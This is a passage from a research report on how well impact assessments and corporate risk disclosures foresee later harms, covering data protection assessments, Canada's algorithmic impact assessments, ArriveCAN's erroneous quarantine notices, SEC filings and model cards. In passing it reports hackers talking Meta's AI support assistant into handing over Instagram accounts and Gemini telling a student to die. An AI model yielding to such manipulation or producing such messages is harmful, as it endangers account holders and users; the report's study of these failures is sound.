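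In another Irish case, the regulator examined twelve data breaches at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta cited pages on its internal wiki as evidence of its precautions. The regulator decided that these pages were not enough on their own to demonstrate compliance, because they gave only a general overview of the security measures. For the same reason, they don't show whether Meta had expected breaches of this kind, or how likely it had thought they were.

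The EDPS survey of 2020 contains the opposite kind of case, in which the text of the assessments is known but the outcome isn't. Several EU institutions had assessed security cameras at buildings on likely routes of political demonstrations. Almost none of the assessors mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from taking part, even though EDPS guidance warned about the effect of cameras on freedom of assembly. Some identified the demonstrators as a potential danger to the building. Nobody records how many people stay away because of the cameras, so it is unknown whether the harm occurred.

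None of the four cases has both a detailed forecast and a measured outcome, because the decisions contain little about the forecast and the surveys contain little about the outcome. The two clearest omissions, the human factor and the effect on protest, were both known types of risk, so these examples can't show whether assessors are worse at foreseeing new types.

### Why the missing record matters

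To judge how well assessments predict harm, researchers need a list of all assessments, not just regulators' decisions about organisations that got into trouble. Suppose that assessors rated 900 data systems as low risk and 100 as high risk, and that 27 of the low-risk systems and 10 of the high-risk ones later leaked data. The ratings were useful, because the high-risk systems leaked about three times as often (10% compared with 3%). But a researcher who could see only the regulator's files on the 37 systems that leaked would find that assessors had rated 27 of them (73%) as low risk, and might conclude that the ratings were nearly worthless. The researcher would need the other 963 assessments to calculate how often systems with each rating leaked.

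Likelihood ratings also need a full list because a single case can neither confirm nor refute them. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance over three years, about five leaks among 100 systems with that rating would confirm it, and 30 would refute it. By contrast, an audit of one mine can compare a forecast arsenic level with a measured one.

Few organisations publish their assessments, which makes it hard to compare them with the harms that later occur. Only two of the 29 respondents to the survey by Hansen and colleagues said that their organisation published its results, although another 12 said that it shared them on request. In 2024 only eight of the 72 EU institutions had a policy of publishing assessments. Iwaya and colleagues cite practitioners who point out that no central register exists, so researchers can't count the unpublished assessments. The published ones are probably more careful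 than most, since organisations have most reason to publish their careful work.

Institutions told the EDPS in 2020 that they did not publish their assessments because no law required it and because doing so might reveal security weaknesses. Iwaya and colleagues also report a worry that people will criticise a project less freely if they know the public will read their comments. These are reasonable objections to publishing the full text, but weaker ones to a register that lists only the type of system, the date, the risks considered and their ratings. Canada's government already publishes the results of its algorithmic impact assessments. A regulator could also compare forecasts with outcomes privately and publish only the totals.

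The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is well placed to check whether systems with high risk ratings later had more leaks, because it has the text of 79 assessments and supervises the institutions that wrote them. The result would still be rough, because if 5% of the systems had a serious leak, that would be only about four systems, too few to show a link with the ratings.

Any such study would also have to choose what counts as harm, and the available records are all incomplete. Breach reports cover leaks and losses, which are the harms that assessors with a background in information security think about most. A study that relied on these reports would test assessors on the harms they know best and miss harm from systems that work as planned. Complaints could cover those systems, but only if people know that an organisation has used their data and can tell that this harmed them.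 A fine shows that a regulator found a violation of the law, but the violation may be missing paperwork, and the timing of the fine depends on how many investigators the regulator has.

### From poor quality to poor foresight

Because the outcome data are missing, most of the evidence concerns the quality of the assessments, but it supports some conclusions about foresight. An assessor who never considers people's rights can't warn that a system will violate them, so at most 42 of the 79 assessments that the EDPS read could have given a proper warning of that kind. The true number is probably lower, since an assessor can consider those rights and still misjudge the risk to them.

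Some of the 37 poor assessments may still have predicted correctly. Most data systems probably never cause serious harm, so a form with every box ticked "no" will often turn out to be right. The EDPS received such a form in 2020, with no explanation attached. In another case, an institution was deciding whether it needed to assess its plan to monitor staff health during the pandemic, which included collecting information about symptoms in employees' households. It answered "no" to the question about vulnerable people, although the households could include children. The EDPS remarked that an unexplained answer does not necessarily lead to the wrong result, but leaves the reasons for it unrecorded.

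A DPIA can be complete, clear and well argued and still make inaccurate forecasts, for example by wrongly assuming that staff will follow an access rule. A reviewer can notice a missing risk by reading the document, but someone has to examine the system in use to find out whether the DPIA misjudged how well a safeguard works.

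## Algorithmic impact assessments: scores, practice and later harm

Canada's federal departments must publish their algorithmic impact assessments, which should make the ratings in them easier to compare with later harm than those in data protection assessments. But departments have published few assessments, and the ratings are only partly forecasts.

### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which makes administrative rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire and sets out its questions and scoring in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department fills in the questionnaire when it begins designing a system and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second version. Each answer earns points for either risk or mitigation.

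| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine the impact level. Level I ("little to no impact") runs up to 25%, Level II ("moderate") from 26% to 50%, Level III ("high") from 51% to 75%, and Level IV ("very high") from 76%. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk points, and otherwise it takes off nothing.

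Suppose a department plans software to sort applications for a disability benefit, and the department's answers earn 90 of 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts the system at Level III. To qualify for the deduction, the department needs 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which is 61.6, so it must earn at least 62. The tool then deducts 13.5 risk points, which leaves 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

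The level sets the department's duties, so a department that reports enough safeguards can reduce the safeguards the government requires of it. Some duties apply at every level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal survey, reports that every department must test its data and model for accuracy and bias before launch.

The deduction is partly reasonable, since a well-protected system may need less outside scrutiny and departments must be ready to show evidence for their answers. Its effect is also limited. A Level III system can drop a level only if its risk score before the deduction is below about 59%, and a system with the maximum score would still be at Level IV, with 85%. But the deduction is the same 15% whatever the safeguards are, so it can't be an estimate of how much they reduce the harm, whereas American mine assessors had to judge what a particular liner would do.

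Missing knowledge can lower the score too. Under the instructions, assessors who don't know an answer should pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because a doubtful safeguard earns the least credit, but it can understate risks, because an unknown risk adds the fewest points. If the team planning the benefit software couldn't answer a few risk questions and lost six points, its total would be 84, or 49.7%, and the system would fall to Level II without any deduction. The Secretariat advises departments to gather the facts first and to include people from several disciplines, which should make such gaps rarer.

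### Whether an impact level is a forecast

The score adds together very different things, such as a system's effects, data and users, so severe effects alone don't guarantee a high level. If an assessor gave the worst answer to the question about the decision and to all 20 questions about impact, and the lowest-scoring answer to every other question, the total would be at most 60 points, or 36%, plus whatever the lowest answers are worth. If they are worth nothing, the system would be at Level II. A system with such grave effects would probably also get points for its data and users.

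The score does not measure how likely a harm is. Levels II, III and IV mostly describe how much is at stake, and a system that decides who receives a disability benefit has a high impact even if it never makes a mistake. Ten years of good service would therefore not prove a Level III rating wrong, and an auditor could hardly count false alarms at that level. Level I comes closest to a forecast, because a system with "little to no impact" should not do serious harm, and an auditor could count the cases where one did. Higher levels also bring stricter duties, so a Level III system might end up causing less harm than an unmonitored Level I system.

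An auditor could, for example, examine an employment insurance system that picks out claims for which recalculating the benefit would change nothing, so that officers can work on other claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system a score of 30 and places it at Level I. The main danger is that the system wrongly picks out a claim whose benefit should have changed, and the claimant receives the wrong amount.

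The department planned for officers to check a random sample of the claims that the system had set aside. These checks are a safeguard, and they can also measure how often the system makes errors. If officers found five errors in 500 claims, the error rate would be about 1%, and the department could multiply that by the total number of claims set aside to estimate how many people had been affected. If it published this estimate beside the Level I rating, outsiders could judge whether "little to no impact" was right.

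### What the public can see

*AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, and that officials acknowledged the quality varied. The rules had been in place for more than five years by then. Twenty-two assessments are too few to show whether the levels predict harm.

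The questionnaire has also grown. An earlier version described by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, with the same percentage ranges for the levels. A Level II rating from that version is therefore based on different questions than one from today's version, and a researcher would have to rescore the older systems before comparing them with newer ones.

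Outside experts now have a larger role. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments did not have to release their peer reviews and that it was unclear when they had to publish their assessments. In 2023 the government required them to publish both before launching a system. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) describes peer review as an expert check of the integrity, technical soundness and ethics of the assessment and its supporting documents. Reviewers do this before launch, so they can't compare the forecast with what happens afterward.

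Many government systems have no public assessment. In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first list of the AI systems that federal departments use or are developing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presented the list as a way to inform Canadians and reduce duplicated work (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues read all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies, for *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). About 39% of the systems were in use and 44% in development.

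Most entries described what a system could do and how much time it would save. They rarely explained how departments trained staff to use it, how staff should treat its results, or how often it was wrong. Some entries signalled uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment. Others covered error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any limits.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search is one of the more serious examples. It flags travellers and goods as high-risk using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers use the matches, so a reader can't tell whether officers must act on a match or can treat it as a hint. The harm from a false match depends on this, since one that an officer may ignore could delay a traveller by a few minutes, while one that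 triggers a compulsory search could make the traveller miss a flight.

The register study also found few signs of completed algorithmic impact assessments. It cites an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment. This doesn't mean the rest broke the rules, because the duty to complete an assessment applies to systems that make or support decisions about people, and many government tools only translate, search or summarise. About 86% of the systems in the register are for the government's own employees.

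The decision about which tools need an assessment can matter more than any answer on the form. Since 2018 the immigration department has used a tool called Chinook, which condenses visa applications so that officers can process them faster. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent. The department says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. The register has no entry under that name, although Das and colleagues say the tool may appear under another. They studied only the register's text, so they can't say whether the systems with the least detailed entries caused more trouble than the rest.

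### The visa triage system

The immigration department did assess a different system, which sorts visitor visa applications made outside Canada. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared that assessment with what applicants wrote online.

The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds applicants eligible in some straightforward cases. An officer then checks whether the applicant can be admitted to Canada and makes the final decision. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, so its analysis shouldn't influence their decisions.

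The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its impact on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department justified this rating by saying that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable decisions and follows the law. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". The model is a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple tests. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

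Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about which facts the system uses, how it defines the tiers, or how a tier affects an application. The assessment mentions tests for gender bias but has little on nationality or wealth. Many of the supporting documents are not public. The assessment lacks detail partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions invite a long answer.

Waiting time is the most important omission. The safeguards may protect applicants well against a wrong automatic refusal, but they do nothing for someone whose application goes to a slow tier. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada and found that about 5% concerned this kind of visa. Applicants compared waiting times and guessed at the rules. One woman, whose application for her parents to visit had been refused, wrote that she was pregnant and needed their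 support before the birth in November. Another user reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390.

These accounts show that delay and uncertainty can harm people in ways the assessment barely considered, but not that the triage system caused the delays. Applicants waited before it existed, and it may have shortened the queue for everybody by freeing officers' time. People with problems are also the most likely to post. The researchers plausibly argue that the gains go mainly to applicants with simple cases, but they had no data on waiting times by tier.

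The department could settle the matter with figures it probably already has. Suppose everyone waited 100 days before the system began, and afterwards the 80% of applicants with routine cases wait 40 days and the 20% with complex cases wait 130. The average wait falls from 100 days to 58, so a report on the average would show a success, although one applicant in five now waits a month longer. If applicants from some countries are much more likely to be placed in the slow tier, the longer waits would fall disproportionately on them. Auditors could check a forecast of the wait in each tier relative to similar visas that the department doesn't sort this way. A forecast of "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms is very hard to audit because it doesn't specify which effects would count.

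### Whether assessors can list the harms that happen

The usefulness of the Canadian form depends on the people who complete it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues report on 107 assessments they carried out with staff who build personalisation, recommendation and subscription systems at an audio-streaming company, and on interviews with eight practitioners. Canadian departments had published only a little over a fifth as many assessments by August 2024. The study covers the difficulties that practitioners face and what they need. The researchers see the lack of common industry standards as a threat to the usefulness of assessments.

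They studied the practice of assessment, so their work doesn't show how often forecasts came true. A streaming company is unusually well placed to measure this, however. If an assessor warned that a new recommendation system would play fewer songs by little-known artists, the company could find out within weeks whether the warning was right. It could compare those artists' share of plays before and after the change, and keep some listeners on the old system as a control group.

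The questions on a form can affect which harms people consider. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, looked at several templates, including Canada's, one from the US government's chief information officers and one from Microsoft. Canada's section on impact lists the same possible effects as the American one, such as those on rights and health, but adds questions about the system's social setting. One is whether the system will make an assessment that no human would otherwise make. That question could lead a team to notice that cheap automation will subject many more people to checks, even if each check is accurate.

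A classroom exercise can show whether one template leads people to think of more harms than another, but not whether the additional harms would occur, because nobody puts the imagined system into use. Software that suggests possible harms to an assessor, such as AHA!, also has to be tested both on whether it leads people to think of more harms and on whether those harms occur. Suppose a team lists 10 possible harms without the software and 30 with it, and five harms later occur. The first list contains three of the five, and the second contains four. The software is useful because it helps the team catch one more harm, but the share of listed harms that occur falls from 30% to 13%, and someone has to read 20 more warnings to find the additional one.

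Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the team does next. A long list is useful to an engineer who can easily test each item. It is much less useful to an official who must decide whether to approve the system and can't tell which four of the 30 warnings deserve attention. The same concern about long lists of impacts appears in the South African study of power stations.

People outside the project may identify harms that the builders wouldn't think of. In San José, California, companies used street images from a city pilot to train software to recognise potholes, illegal dumping and obstructed bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. A journalist's report on this drew a fierce public reaction. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* says the city's privacy office had expected such concerns and was already working with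 the institute on an assessment in which community groups could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Residents are more likely to ask what the city will do with a map of tents than engineers are, since engineers might check only how often the software makes mistakes.

Data & Society helped design that process, so its account is not neutral. The office also foresaw an objection, which is easier than foreseeing a harm. The worry would count as a correct forecast of harm only if there were evidence that the city or someone else had used the detections against homeless people. Metcalf and colleagues, who think that assessors and the people affected must agree on what to count, would reply that the residents' concerns should shape the assessment even if that evidence never appears.

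### A failure with an assessment on file

During the pandemic, people entering Canada used an app called ArriveCAN to submit their travel and health details. Fully vaccinated travellers didn't have to quarantine. In October 2021 the government released an algorithmic impact assessment for the app's "proof of vaccination recognition", which scanned travellers' vaccination certificates and read the text automatically (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, 2021). The Open Government Portal still lists the assessment.

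Eight months later, the app told about 10,200 travellers to quarantine by mistake. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) traces the error to version 3.0, released on 28 June 2022. If people using Apple devices selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, the app never determined whether the travellers were exempt and kept the default answer that they were not. It then sent them notifications and emails telling them to quarantine and report on their health or risk fines of up to $5,000.

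Border officers reviewed travellers' forms, but this didn't expose the error. Their own computer program separately and correctly worked out whether each traveller was exempt, so the officers let people through as normal. The app sent the wrong instructions afterwards, without any officer taking part. The border agency found the defect on 14 July and fixed it by 20 July. The public health agency emailed the travellers on 26 July and again on 4 August to say they could ignore the messages.

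The 2021 ArriveCAN assessment describes the reading of certificates, but the defect was in how the app handled saved forms. An auditor who compared the assessment with the scanning software's later performance could find every forecast correct, while a traveller who stayed home for two weeks for no reason would see a missed harm. The Utah railway assessment similarly left out the oil wells, but there the law set the boundary. In ArriveCAN's case the boundary ran between two parts of one app, and a traveller would have no reason to know it existed.

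The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the border agency had already considered this kind of error. By 27 April 2022, two months before the faulty version, the agency's contact page had a form for travellers who received quarantine notifications despite qualifying as fully vaccinated. The agency also said it had been advising such travellers since before the defect appeared. Some wrong notifications had therefore probably already occurred, so the danger was easy to foresee. But nobody used this knowledge to decide what to test most thoroughly.

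The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version, and over 2,700 more to check older features still worked. It argued that nobody can find every error before a release, and that the emergency rules changed so often that it had issued 177 releases in two and a half years. The Commissioner agreed that perfection was impossible but was unconvinced by the rest. The app was more than two years old, no urgent change in the rules had caused the defect, and the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form on an Apple device was unusual. The Commissioner thought an agency should first identify the errors that would hurt people most and then test hardest for those.

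An impact assessment could be used to guide testing. The team would write down "a vaccinated traveller is told to quarantine" as a serious harm, list the ways the app could produce it, and test each one in every release. Testers can't work out what to test from a single score for the whole system. The agency eventually added 100 tests of the "save" feature, which would probably have caught the defect if it had run them in June.

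A true answer on the form can mislead, as the officers' reviews show. The agency listed these reviews among its steps to ensure accuracy, and officers did carry them out. A department could honestly report such reviews as a safeguard and earn mitigation points for them. The Commissioner proposed a stricter standard. Where a system relies on people for decisions that could seriously harm someone, a named person should have to take a definite action before anything happens to the traveller. Under that rule, the app could not have ordered anyone into quarantine on its own.

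A single case that came to light through a complaint can't show how often assessments fail. A more complete list of failures would have to come from incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI systems, but these are also incomplete.

### Fundamental rights assessments in Europe

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The Dutch government had already tested its own version, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment, in pilot projects. The report from the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommends exploring whether and how to align the Dutch assessment with Article 27, and clarifying how it relates to the other assessments organisations must already complete.

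The report also recommends that municipalities using the same algorithm coordinate their assessments and share what they learn. This would save work and could produce the comparison that is missing in Canada. Suppose 30 municipalities use the same software to select benefit claims for investigation. Ten forecast that it will pick out single parents too often, and 20 don't mention the possibility. If all 30 then record whom they investigated and how many of those people had done nothing wrong, a researcher could see whether the harm occurred in the places that forecast it, and whether those ten did anything to prevent it. If the municipalities all copied one shared assessment, they would save more time, but they would all make the same forecast, so this comparison would be impossible.

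## AI companies' advance disclosures compared with recorded incidents

Companies listed on American stock markets must warn investors every year about the risks they face, and many now list AI among them. These warnings are public and dated, so researchers can compare them with later harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for AI incidents, defined as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm.

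### Matching warnings to incidents

The team took its incidents from three public sources: the AI Incident Database, a similar collection called AIAAIC, and a monitor run by the OECD. After merging duplicates, it had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It also collected 18,229 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 328 companies that had each provided or used the AI system in at least one incident.

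To compare the filings with the incidents, the team sorted both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn from earlier research. The types include discrimination, false information and fraud. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the sorting, and a smaller model rechecked part of it. On test samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, Opus agreed closely with a human coder.

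For each incident, the team looked for a warning of the same type of harm in the company's latest annual report and any quarterly reports since, then checked the next report after the incident. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in January that its AI could produce "harmful content", and it repeated the warning the next year. Also in November 2024, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned of that type of harm, and it did not do so in its next report.

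Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings both before and after.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% | Gemini's message to the student |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% | Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image on its own |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% | Meta's advertising systems collected data from under-18s |
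| Never | 950 | 50.0% | Lost traffic at Turkish news outlets |

A check on foresight should count the first and third rows, which add up to 852 incidents, or 45%.

### Which harms companies warned about

Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 62% of system failures, such as crashes, false answers and security holes, and for 1% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the news media or concentration of power. Including disclosures that first appeared after the incident, the figures were 67% and 2%.

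American law helps to explain the gap. A company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When a car crashes with its driver-assistance system switched on, the manufacturer may face lawsuits and a recall, which cost investors money. When a change to a search engine deprives newspapers of readers, hardly anyone can make the company pay. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the AI safety and failure category, companies warned only of harm to themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't see what the incidents cost companies, so they can't rule out that some companies kept quiet about real financial risks.

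Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance in its filings for only 8 of its 150 incidents. But the filings are not impact assessments, and a missing warning doesn't show that a company failed to foresee the harm. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and the fumes injured workers. Amazon's filings never mentioned that type of risk. Its safety staff may have thought of it, but injuries in one warehouse are unlikely to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size.

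The incentives also differ from those at the American mines, where a forecast of serious pollution could block approval. Nobody approves or refuses an AI system based on an annual report. A company may be sued for failing to warn of a risk but loses little by warning too much, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

### How little a match proves

In August 2018 Microsoft warned investors that AI algorithms "may be flawed" and that datasets could contain biased information. That November, one of the databases recorded a study in which Microsoft's facial analysis software attributed more negative emotions to the faces of black basketball players than to those of white players. The warning matches the incident, but Microsoft named no product and gave no likelihood or scale, so a biased result from any of its systems in any later year would also have matched.

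The team had two AI models read a sample of 94 incidents where companies had disclosed the risk both beforehand and afterward. One model judged that the advance warning described the harm for the same kind of system in 46 cases, only in general terms in 43, and not at all in five. If the sample is typical, companies had given a specific advance warning for about 22% of the 1,901 incidents. More than half of the specific warnings in the sample came from Tesla. Its warning was partly a report of past harm, because it told investors in 2021 that its cars had already been involved in fatal accidents and that it expected more.

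The results also depend on how finely the risk types divide up harm, so the team repeated the comparison with broader categories.

| What counted as a match | All incidents never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Harms to society never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad category, out of seven | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

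The figure for harms to society changes most. With seven categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to the news media, because both fall under misinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore preferred the 24 types. The bottom row, which doesn't depend on the categories, shows that about a quarter of the incidents involved companies that had not mentioned any AI harm.

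In another check, the team shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents within a year. Judging by the shuffled data, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society if the type of harm made no difference. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so the gap between the two types is not simply due to some companies warning more than others. But shuffling barely changes each company's mix of incidents for the year, so this check can't show whether a company's warnings fit its own incidents any better than a competitor's warnings would. Swapping the filings of similar companies could show that.

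A more basic limit is that the study began with harms that had occurred, so it can measure how many of those harms companies had disclosed as risks, but not how many disclosed risks never led to harm. A company that listed all 24 risk types in every report would therefore get a perfect score.

Companies rarely updated their warnings in response to incidents. Warnings from both before and after were available for 845 incidents. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 378 of these, and after another 368 they made only changes that added nothing about that type of risk. In April 2026, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta added AI agents to the list of risks in its next quarterly report but did not acknowledge that the harm had already happened.

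### When every company gives the same warning

Cybersecurity has a longer record of warnings and later harm. For *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009) searched newspapers and technology sites and found 101 security breaches at 62 listed companies between 1997 and 2008. They randomly chose another 62 companies without any breaches and collected 77 warnings about information security from the annual reports of both groups. They then used software to group the warnings by vocabulary and to predict from those groups which companies had a breach.

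The predictions were right about 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Warnings that described action, such as steps the company was taking, were less likely to precede a breach. The wording therefore seems to have had some predictive value, although the sample was small. In reality, far fewer than half of companies had breaches, so an investor using the same method would have had far more false alarms.

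*SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compares annual reports from before and after the SEC's October 2011 guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks. Companies that included a cybersecurity warning before the guidance were more likely to report an incident later, but after the guidance the link was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have led companies to include a warning whatever their level of risk. They still thought the SEC was right to emphasise the subject.

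An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have weak security and a 20% chance of a breach, while the other 800 have a 2% chance. When warnings are voluntary, 150 of the weak companies and 50 of the others give one. About 31 of the 200 companies that warn have a breach (16%), compared with 25 of the 800 that don't (3%). Then a regulator encourages everyone to warn, and all 1,000 do. The same 56 companies have breaches, but the breach rate among companies that warn is now 5.6%, the average for all companies, so a warning no longer helps investors identify the riskier ones.

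The share of breaches that followed a warning has risen from 55% to 100%. A study that counted only this share would report a great improvement in foresight, even though the warnings no longer help tell companies apart by risk. An assessor who rates every project "low risk" makes the opposite error, and those ratings don't help tell projects apart either.

AI warnings may be following the same pattern. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual reports, found that 4% of companies mentioned AI risk in 2020 and over 43% in 2024, often in generic terms. Among the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues followed, the share disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026.

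The timing suggests that most of these companies were not responding to their own experience. The team found 972 cases of a company disclosing a risk type for the first time, 27% of them in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. ChatGPT's release may have increased the danger for many companies at once, so some of the new warnings were probably justified. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but generic warnings could explain much of that fall.

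Warnings of harm to society can't help an investor tell companies apart either, because they are too rare. At most 2% of companies gave one in any quarter.

Disclosures would be more useful if they gave details that differ between companies, such as the product concerned, how often it fails and what the company does about it. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026) examined 3,440 of these descriptions and found that they varied in quality. If companies with poor descriptions later had more breaches, the rule would have restored some of the information lost after 2011.

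### Model cards and fraud

Developers often publish an AI model with a model card, a short document on what the model does and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

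The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, including repeats. Rao and colleagues used an AI model to sort these mentions and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into seven categories. They compared both with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks that researchers have described. Its compilers had already sorted these risks into the same categories by hand.

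| Category | Developers' risk mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm to the economy, society or the environment | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up about two-thirds of the recorded incidents of malicious use. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Developers seldom mentioned such uses, and their descriptions were sometimes vague. The model card for one text-to-video model listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces" without explaining how someone might misuse them.

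Much of the difference may arise because developers can measure a model's errors on their own computers but can't test in the same way what a criminal will do with it. The comparison doesn't test whether individual forecasts came true, because Rao and colleagues compared overall shares and did not link each model to its own incidents. The card for a model that labels photographs of birds, for example, has no reason to mention fraud. Some of the incidents, including the one with the Amazon robot, also happened years before the cards were written. The figures do show where developers direct their attention, and fraud receives much less of it than its prominence in the news would suggest.

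Fraud is also less prominent in the study of securities filings than in the databases it drew on. Malicious use made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those the team could match to filings. In many cases the records named no company that had provided or used the system.

### What the incident databases leave out

All of these comparisons use the databases as the record of what went wrong, but the databases rely heavily on news reports. Companies rarely have to report AI incidents to the public, and they reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but only to the authorities.

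Journalists write most about large companies in English-speaking countries, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. This concentration probably makes the disclosure record look better than it is among ordinary companies. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had disclosed the risk type in advance for 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which accounts for more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet and publishes its forecasts in system cards instead of securities filings.

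Journalists are more likely to report sudden events with an identifiable victim, such as a chatbot insulting a student, than gradual harms, such as a slow decline in the quality of jobs. Rao and colleagues therefore do not think researchers were wrong to worry about harms that seldom appear in the databases. An auditor who treated the databases as complete would count those worries as false alarms, and could just as easily miss the longer waits that some Canadian visa applicants may have faced.

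Entries in AI incident databases differ in reliability and scale. Some record unproven allegations. Each database defines an incident differently, and Allmendinger and colleagues counted a single harmful message and a long-running episode affecting thousands of people as one incident each.

Dating incidents by when they entered the database can make companies' disclosures look more predictive than they were. Where the team knew both the date the harm began and the date of entry, the entry came a median of 117 days later. When the team used the entry date for every incident, another 106 incidents appeared to have had an advance warning, because the company had filed a report between the start of the harm and the entry.

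The databases also don't record how often people use each system. If one chatbot has 50 recorded incidents and another has five, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users. Without figures on use, nobody can calculate the rate of harm that an assessor would need to forecast.

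## Whether assessments reduce harms they do not predict

In the comparisons so far, a forecast counts as a success if it came true. People who value assessment as a process think this is the wrong test. To them, an assessment does its job when someone reads that a project will cause harm and changes the project, which makes the forecast wrong.

A developer can respond to an assessment by redesigning the project, withdrawing it or monitoring it more closely, and any of these can also prevent a harm that the assessor did not foresee. Withdrawing a plan for a quarry prevents all the damage the quarry would have done, including damage missing from the assessment. A redesign helps only when the unforeseen harm has the same cause as the foreseen one. Moving a road to protect newts in a pond also saves rare orchids beside the pond that the assessor overlooked, but it does not help a village that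 is now closer to the traffic. Monitoring detects unforeseen harms only if the team looks beyond the effects on its list.

### How prevention makes a good forecast look bad

Suppose an assessor studies 100 road schemes and warns that 20 will flood nearby homes. If the designers ignored her, 15 of those 20 would cause floods, as would 5 of the 80 she cleared. Instead, the designers fit bigger drains at 16 of the 20, and the drains work. Without them, 12 of those 16 schemes would have caused floods.

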